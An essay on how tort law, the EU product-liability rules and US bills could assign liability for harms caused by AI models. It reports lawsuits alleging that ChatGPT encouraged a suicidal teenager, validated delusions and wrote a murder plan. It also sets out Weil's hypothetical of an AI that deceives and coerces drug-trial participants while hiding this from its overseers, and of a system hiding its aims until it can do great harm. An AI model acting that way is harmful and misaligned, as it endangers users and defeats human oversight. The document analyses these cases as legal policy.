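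The difficulty disappears if releasing the model at all was careless, because without the release there would have been no advice. Weil rules this out, but Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Few claimants could say that a general-purpose chatbot is too harmful for anyone to use.

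### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

The claimant may also struggle to prove breach, because the company holds the evidence and few outsiders can interpret it. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading developers founded and largely staff many of the independent organisations that test frontier models. These testers may still hold shares in their old employers, and they depend on the developers for access. Claimants could find it hard to hire an expert willing to testify, and those who expect an expensive case will settle for less or never sue.

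The old doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself") deals with a similar problem. An accident may itself be evidence of negligence if that kind of accident would not normally happen without negligence. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. He couldn't say what had gone wrong in the warehouse, but barrels do not usually fall out of windows when people handle them carefully.

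Ramakrishnan proposes that if an AI model clearly malfunctions, for instance by urging a user to kill himself, the claimant should reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer. He suggests defining a malfunction either as behavior that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as behavior that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. In products liability, many states already treat an obvious malfunction as evidence of a defect.

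Some versions of res ipsa require the defendant to have had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury. That requirement is harder to apply to chatbots, because their answers depend partly on the user. Ramakrishnan prefers the version that requires this type of accident to ordinarily result from the negligence of people in the defendant's position.

The proposal to infer negligence from a malfunction is open to challenge. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will probably say something terrible to one of them however carefully the developer tested it, so a single bad answer is weak evidence of negligence. Weeks of encouragement to a suicidal teenager are much stronger evidence, because the developer had many chances to catch the problem through monitoring. If careful testing or monitoring normally prevents such behaviour, the malfunction also suggests that the lack of care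 caused the harm.

He also mentions a stronger version, in which the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. Some courts would resist this. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise.

### The EU's abandoned presumption

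In September 2022 the European Commission proposed to ease proof of both breach and causation by statute. Its AI Liability Directive would have left each country's fault-based law in place, but courts would have presumed a causal link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions held:

- the defendant had breached a duty of care, in EU or national law, that was directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred;
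- it was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that this fault had influenced the output, or the system's failure to produce one;
- the claimant had proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

This presumption would have established most of what tortious-aspect causation requires. The man on warfarin would still have had to prove that skipping the test breached a relevant duty and that the advice caused his bleeding, but not that the test would have changed the advice. The developer could have tried to rebut the presumption by proving that the test would not have changed it.

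For systems that the EU's AI Act does not class as "high-risk", probably including ordinary chatbots, the presumption applied only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove. For high-risk systems, the defendant could avoid the presumption by showing that the claimant had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove causation.

The evidence-disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems. If a claimant made a plausible case that such a system had caused damage, a court could order its provider or user to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protected trade secrets. If the defendant refused, the court would presume that the defendant had breached the duty in question unless the defendant proved otherwise.

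In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and it did so later that year. The new Product Liability Directive remains, and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems.

Under the new directive's own evidence rules, courts can order manufacturers to disclose evidence. They will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The malfunction rule resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal. Courts will presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. They can also presume a defect or causation when the claimant has shown that it is likely but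 technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

The directive is better for many injured consumers than the proposal the Commission withdrew, because they don't have to prove fault. But it doesn't cover claims by companies, purely financial losses or discrimination, and it generally doesn't apply to a business that merely uses a defective AI system. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. In those cases claimants must rely on national fault-based law, without the help the withdrawn proposal would have offered.

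Harmful advice could also fall outside product liability. In *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021), decided under the old directive, a newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive's preamble likewise distinguishes products from information. A developer may argue that its chatbot's answers are information, while the claimant will reply that software that generates dangerous answers is defective.

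### Harm through another person's choice

Causation is more contentious when someone else chooses to cause the harm. A developer may argue that a user's crime was an intervening act that broke the causal chain between the developer's carelessness and the injury. US courts often reject this argument if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), a case Ramakrishnan cites, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory that keeps anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

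Foreseeability alone is not always enough to establish liability. Every car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive dangerously, but courts have held that dealers need not check whether buyers have a valid licence. Judges are similarly wary of asking juries to decide how gun shops should screen ordinary customers. Ramakrishnan applies the same reasoning to a model that teaches programming so well that a novice can break into other people's accounts. He thinks it highly implausible that the developer should be liable simply because it made the crime possible.

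Under the rule of negligent entrustment, however, someone who hands over a dangerous thing is liable if they knew or should have known that the recipient was likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a store sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court allowed her claim against the store. Congress has since shielded gun sellers from most suits over their customers' crimes, but it left an exception for negligent entrustment.

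A chatbot's users often reveal far more than a gun shop's customers do. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fuelled a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then wrote a "personalized plan" to help her kill him. A shop clerk who heard such a plan would have to refuse the sale. But perhaps no employee of the developer reads the chatbot's conversations, so a court would have to decide whether the developer should have known their contents. Several developers now monitor conversations for signs of distress, which makes it harder for the others to say that they could not have known.

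### Hosted models and downloaded weights

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still refuse a request, notice a pattern in a customer's requests or close an account after the customer has started using the model. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account locked until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her.

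Nobody can lock a model whose weights are already on the user's computer, and the user may remove its safeguards. A claimant therefore has to focus on what the developer did before release: how it tested the model, what misuse it could foresee, and whether it should have published the weights.

Hosted access also produces logs, but if criminals attack a power company with the help of a downloaded model, the company may never learn which model they used. Ramakrishnan observes that this gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier form of release. He argues that negligence at least gives them a reason not to, because a developer that publishes weights without good reason is more likely to be found careless. But that deterrent works only if victims can identify the model, because otherwise they have no claim against its developer, however careless the release was.

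Courts have occasionally let plaintiffs recover without this kind of evidence. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women injured by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which company had made it. California's Supreme Court let them recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its market share. This approach depended on the drug being essentially the same whoever made it. AI models, however, differ in their abilities and safeguards, and the number of downloads is a poor measure of criminal use.

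### The suits against OpenAI

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, and they claim wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Ramakrishnan, OpenAI says in its answer that its tests covered users' mental health and that Adam had a pre-existing mental illness.

The illness alone does not defeat the claim, because a death can have several but-for causes. But even if the testing was rushed, the family must show that longer testing would probably have led to safeguards that would have saved him. Their best evidence may be a post OpenAI published the day they sued, which acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation went on. Testing long conversations might have exposed that weakness before release.

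Another allegation involves fewer causal steps. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is true, the family can ask whether the boy would have lived if the conversations had stopped, without having to guess what a test would have found.

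*First County Bank v. OpenAI* involves a crime by a third person. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The bank is suing as executor of Adams's estate and alleges that ChatGPT convinced Soelberg he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Soelberg's estate has brought a separate federal suit, which OpenAI has failed to stop.

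Adams had not chosen to use the chatbot, so nobody can say that she accepted its risks. Her estate will still have to show that her son would probably not have killed her if OpenAI had taken reasonable care. Ramakrishnan argues that a jury should be able to infer negligence from certain malfunctions, and treats the validation of a psychotic user's delusions as a central example. That inference would help the estate prove breach, but OpenAI could still point to the son's illness to contest causation.

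In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered these two cases coordinated with about ten others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported that he put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned. Four of the eight suits discussed in the lawyers' motion rely on negligence per se, the doctrine that breaking a safety law can establish carelessness, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Even if that argument succeeds, the plaintiffs will still have to prove causation. The allegations in both cases remain unproved.

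The claimant in the federal lawsuit over the Florida State University mass shooting alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. Law360 reported that in September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it lacked knowledge and had no duty to warn.

The argument is strong if the complaint is that OpenAI failed to report the gunman. A company with no warning of an attack is like the car dealer, and even a company with some warning could say that a call to the police might not have stopped him. The argument is weaker against a claim that the chatbot encouraged him. The reasoning in *Garcia*, that releasing a dangerous app can itself create a duty, would then help the claimant. She would still have to show that the encouragement made a difference, since he may already have decided to kill.

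### Automated driving

Suits over automated driving have gone further, because a jury has decided one of them. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked Chevrolet, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

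The claims against Tesla that went to trial in *Benavides v. Tesla* were for strict products liability. The claimants argued that Autopilot's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately. The judge had dismissed a claim of negligent misrepresentation before trial. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million of the $129 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages, which are awarded for reckless or malicious conduct.

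In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). Tesla appealed, and in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia urged the appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Three times Tesla's share of the compensation would be about $128 million. Since the verdict, Tesla has settled other suits before trial, including one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine.

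Causation is often easier to investigate in these cases, because a car records what its driver did. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a crash in which a Model 3 ran into a Texas family's home and killed a grandmother. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot and makes it hard to blame the software. But a driver's mistake does not clear the manufacturer if the design or the warnings made such a mistake more likely. McGee also had his foot on the accelerator, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

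Ramakrishnan argues that courts can judge self-driving cars in negligence without looking inside the software, by examining accident rates, company policies and decisions about release. *Benavides* neither confirms nor refutes this, because products liability allowed the jury to award compensation without finding Tesla negligent. The claimants still had to prove that the defect or the poor warnings caused the crash. Fault still mattered, because the jury divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla and could award punitive damages only for conduct worse than ordinary negligence. Most of the money Tesla was ordered to pay therefore depended on how badly the jury thought the company had behaved.

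## Whether negligence gives developers enough reason to prevent large harms

Tesla can afford the damages in *Benavides*, but no developer could pay for the harm if its AI model helped to kill a million people. The threat of a lawsuit would then be useful mainly for influencing the developer's decisions beforehand.

Gabriel Weil, who doubts that claimants can prove causation in negligence, also thinks negligence gives developers too little reason to prevent large harms. He argued this in 2024 in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the Oregon Law Review is due to publish in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. His starting point is that developers keep the profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. On the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a company with a 50% chance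 of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. He argues that the world loses from this bet even though the company gains on average.

### Whether to build or release at all

Economists distinguish the level of care (how carefully someone does something) from the level of activity (how much of it they do, if any). Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, argues that negligence governs only the level of care. If an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way. They would check whether a company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built a system that nobody knew how to control.

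He takes this further in a 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, which Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that some failures may come from behaviour that current science cannot predict or prevent, in which case there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken".

Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. He accepts that few judges would let a jury find a truck driver careless for taking a longer, prettier route. But releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can count as a lack of care, and courts have been willing to condemn an activity altogether. In *Lance v. Wyeth*, the Pennsylvania drug case, the court described a range of duties running from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the drug off the market. In the English case of *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman outside the ground. Lord Reid said that if people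 could not play there without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. (She lost, because the risk was small.)

Society also accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but Ramakrishnan sees no similar acceptance of releasing a model that might behave dangerously in ways nobody can prevent. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and he thinks a developer that did so would risk punitive damages. The developers all say they took reasonable precautions.

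Courts probably can do what Ramakrishnan describes, but it is less certain that they will. A drug has a few approved uses and trial data on its risks, whereas a general-purpose model may help hundreds of millions of people, and a jury would have to weigh all those benefits against one disaster. Judges can keep such a question from the jury by ruling that there was no duty, and the American Law Institute's summary of negligence law recognises that a claim against the mere manufacture of a product may justify that ruling. Weil's prediction therefore looks more plausible for a popular chatbot than for a model whose developer had found that it could design a pathogen.

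### Paying for the risk that remains

A developer that takes every precaution the law requires still leaves some risk. In the earlier example of three safety regimes, even the comprehensive one leaves an expected loss of $200 million. Under negligence, the developer pays none of it. Suppose $50 million of new research would halve that risk. The research would be worth doing, but negligence law would give the developer no reason to do it unless a court would call the omission careless. Under strict liability, a developer rich enough to pay for the whole harm would fund the research, because it would cut the developer's expected liability by $100 million.

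Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, considers this a major advantage of strict liability. Nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so he wants developers to look for new precautions rather than just adopt established ones. If they can't find any, he wants them to consider waiting.

The main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm, although they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose a medical chatbot is worth $300 million a year to society, of which its developer keeps $50 million. The developer takes reasonable care, but the chatbot's wrong diagnoses still cause $100 million of harm a year. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $50 million a year and withdraw the chatbot, even though society is $200 million a year better off with it. Under negligence, the chatbot can stay on the market.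 Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is especially serious for general-purpose models because their benefits spread so widely. He says liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market.

Weil would address this with subsidies, such as grants, tax credits and prizes for beneficial work. Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy to the company doesn't affect its decision about a particular answer. Under strict liability, the company would still have reason to make its model refuse questions about safe doses of medicine, however large its grant. Only a payment tied to that kind of answer would help, and a legislature could hardly list such payments for a technology with so many uses.

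The objection is weaker if strict liability covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities. Weil told AXRP that courts could extend the doctrine to systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals, though he doesn't expect them to do so by default. Ramakrishnan points out that courts usually apply the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. The American Law Institute's latest version of the doctrine also excludes activities in common usage, and this exclusion may come to cover dangerous capabilities because they will probably spread to many developers.

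He also doubts that courts could decide which models are abnormally dangerous. A model that can attack a power grid unaided seems to qualify, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated code is harder to classify because defenders need that skill as much as attackers do. The decision looks easier in biology, where few people have a legitimate need for a model that can design new pathogens, and a narrow rule there would sacrifice fewer benefits.

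### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

Strict liability works less well when a developer is judgment-proof, meaning that the damages exceed its assets and insurance. Ramakrishnan gives the developer in the three-regime example $5 billion in assets. Assume it has no insurance and cares only about its average cost. A catastrophe does $200 billion of harm, but the developer can lose only $5 billion.

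| Safety regime | Cost of safety | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payment under strict liability | Total cost to developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

The developer stops at the basic regime because moving to the advanced one would cost another $40 million and save the developer only $25 million, even though it would avert $1 billion of expected harm.

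Negligence can do better, because a careful developer pays no damages. If courts require the advanced regime, the developer will adopt it, since it can spend $50 million and owe nothing, whereas the basic regime would cost it $60 million on average. But if courts require the comprehensive regime, which costs $200 million, the developer will go back to the basic one, which still costs it only $60 million. On Ramakrishnan's own figures, then, the incentive is too weak to make this developer adopt the comprehensive regime, although he writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stricter regimes.

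This is a problem for negligence because the Hand formula requires the comprehensive regime here. A court that applied the formula correctly would get less safety than one that set the standard too low. Uncertainty about the standard could help, because the developer would still pay for the advanced regime if it saw more than a 60% chance that a jury would accept that regime as reasonable.

Wealthier developers have more to lose. With the same figures, a developer with more than $37.5 billion in assets would buy the comprehensive regime under strict liability. Under a negligence rule that required that regime, $30 billion would be enough. The largest technology companies have more than that, but the harm could also be larger. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cause $1 trillion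 of damage with one release and $5 trillion with the other, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release would give it a better chance of convincing a jury that it was careful.

Liability can even make a developer more reckless after a disaster. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, and Ramakrishnan warns that it might rush into something riskier in the hope of earning enough to survive. He thinks negligence liability may reduce this danger, because the company might still win its case and would not want to look reckless to the jury.

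### Insurance and punitive damages

Weil agrees that ordinary damages cannot deal with harms this large, even under strict liability. He would require developers to carry insurance coverage that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could not deploy a model unless it found a policy it could afford or raised enough capital to cover the risk itself. Insurers would also restrain executives who don't believe in the danger.

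Insurance policies currently cover at most around $10 billion, according to his interview with AXRP. Suppose the developer with $5 billion in assets bought that much cover, at a premium that matched its actual risk. Under strict liability, the advanced regime would then cost it $125 million in total and the basic one $160 million, so it would switch to the advanced regime. The comprehensive regime would cost $215 million and still not be worth buying, because $185 billion of the harm would remain unpaid. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) similarly recommends compulsory insurance for certain AI applications, strict liability for some AI harms and larger punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

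Weil would use punitive damages to make developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens. In Weil's example, a company uses an AI system to run a trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

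Weil gives the general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>)

- S is one claimant's punitive damages.
- N is the expected harm too large to compensate, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or deployed the system.
- C<sub>P</sub> is the claimant's compensatory damages, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total expected harm of the kind a developer could pay for.
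- E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against the claimant's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E<sub>A</sub> is the average of that measure across all the compensable injuries.

E<sub>P</sub> is 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if they would cut that risk by only 10%. The largest awards therefore go to people whose injuries are most closely connected to the catastrophe. In the drug trial, N is $2 billion, each participant suffers a hundredth of the compensable harm, and the last fraction is 1 because all their injuries are alike.

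Weil defines C<sub>T</sub> as expected harm but suggests that juries could largely rely on the harm the system actually did, which could make the award too small. Suppose there was only one chance in ten that the trial would go wrong in this way. A developer that had to pay $2 billion one time in ten would budget for $200 million, a tenth of the risk it had created. To make it budget for the full amount, the award would have to be $20 billion, twice the largest insurance policy available, and the developer might again be unable to pay.

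N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggests that independent testers examine particular routes to catastrophe and estimate both the chance that the system is capable of each one and the chance that it would take that route if it were. Opposing experts would argue over the estimates in court. He told AXRP that juries need only be roughly right, provided they don't err systematically in one direction. But if experts disagree by a factor of a thousand, each participant in the drug trial could get $20 million or $20,000.

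The law is also a serious obstacle. Weil thinks claimants could rarely prove the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require. Constitutional due process also limits the size of awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be valid. Weil's participants would receive 200 times their compensation. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of the imagined catastrophe would be outside it. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld an award 526 times the compensation and several justices considered the harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused.

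He does not expect courts to make the change. Two prominent scholars, Polinsky and Shavell, argued long ago for basing punitive damages on the chance that a wrongdoer would escape liability, and courts did not follow them. He told AXRP that a legislature could drop the recklessness requirement, and that a statute would give companies fair warning and so might reduce the constitutional difficulty. Fair warning may not be enough, however, to overcome the rule in *Philip Morris*.

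Even a valid statute might lead developers to suppress small accidents without reducing the large risk. A company could train its model not to deceive people in drug trials and leave it just as likely to deceive them elsewhere. Weil acknowledges this problem. The formula reduces punitive damages for injuries only loosely connected to the larger risk, but a jury can apply it only after an accident. Weil also concedes that the approach works badly if developers expect few near misses. A system that hid its aims until it could do great harm might produce no near misses.

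Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another proposal, under which the leading developers would share liability for one another's catastrophes. Each would then have a reason to share safety tools with its rivals. Sharing liability would also make more money available, but a careful company could have to pay for a catastrophe caused by a competitor it could not control.

### Reasons not to look for risks

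Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence, he concedes that liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A company that tests for a danger can cite the test as evidence of care. But if the test finds the danger, it also shows that the company knew about it, which may expose the company to punitive damages. Makers of drugs and cars face similar incentives, but regulators give them reasons to test anyway. The problem is worse for AI because developers have most of the expertise and society relies on them to discover the risks.

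Strict liability would not solve this, because evidence that a model is dangerous would still help claimants prove causation. Negligence at least gives claimants a reason to find out what a company knew, and private lawsuits have helped cause car recalls. Weil's punitive damages might make developers more reluctant to test, because an alarming estimate of N would greatly increase what they owed. His standard also covers what a developer should have known, but claimants would find it harder to prove a risk that nobody had measured.

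Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to investigate and disclose harms or fail to hire independent auditors. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not used independent auditors or had skipped a precaution that a comparable developer took. The people who make the decisions would then face liability even if the company was bankrupt.

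He doubts that these changes would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs, with independent bodies checking their work. In a 2024 newspaper article he had argued that detailed regulation might be premature and that tort law should come first, but he now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

Weil replies that regulators would have to estimate the same risks earlier and with less information than a jury has after an accident. They would also have to know what precautions to require. He accepts some regulation, including compulsory insurance and perhaps direct rules for open models, so the disagreement is mostly about which tool to rely on most. His argument is strongest where the right precautions are unknown. But regulators can require a company to test and report without knowing how to make its model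 safe, and Ramakrishnan's case depends mainly on those duties.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND survey of 24 US experts, who judged 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for limiting catastrophic AI harm. The experts thought incentives to find and disclose risks were among the most promising, along with voluntary safety standards, and mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards among the least. The survey supports Ramakrishnan's concern about disclosure more than his remedy. But the experts considered feasibility as well as desirability and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years, so their doubts about audits may partly reflect politics. They also answered in early 2025, before California and New York passed their disclosure laws.

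### Two opposite bills in Congress

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) contrasts the "stick" of ordinary tort liability with the "carrot" of immunity for developers that accept measures such as audits and disclosure. Members of Congress proposed versions of both approaches in 2025.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June. It would protect a developer from civil suits over its product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card (a summary of the model's training, testing and limits) and the specification for how the model should behave. It would also have to give professionals clear, up-to-date documentation of the product's known failures. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

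Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal products liability claim against their developers. People could sue over a defective design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty or a defect that made the system unreasonably dangerous.

The RISE Act would reduce the penalty for disclosing a risk, but a developer that had published its model's flaws would have less reason to fix them. The AI LEAD Act would keep the pressure on developers to fix flaws, but could make them more afraid of creating damaging evidence. It would not necessarily impose the strict liability that Weil wants. He told AXRP that a claim over a defective design usually requires a reasonable alternative design, which is hard to identify when nobody knows how to build a safe system.

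Neither bill would do much about the largest harms. The RISE Act is about mistakes in professional work, and a products liability award is worth no more than the developer can pay. Either bill will lapse if it has not become law by January 3, 2027, when the Congress it was introduced in ends.
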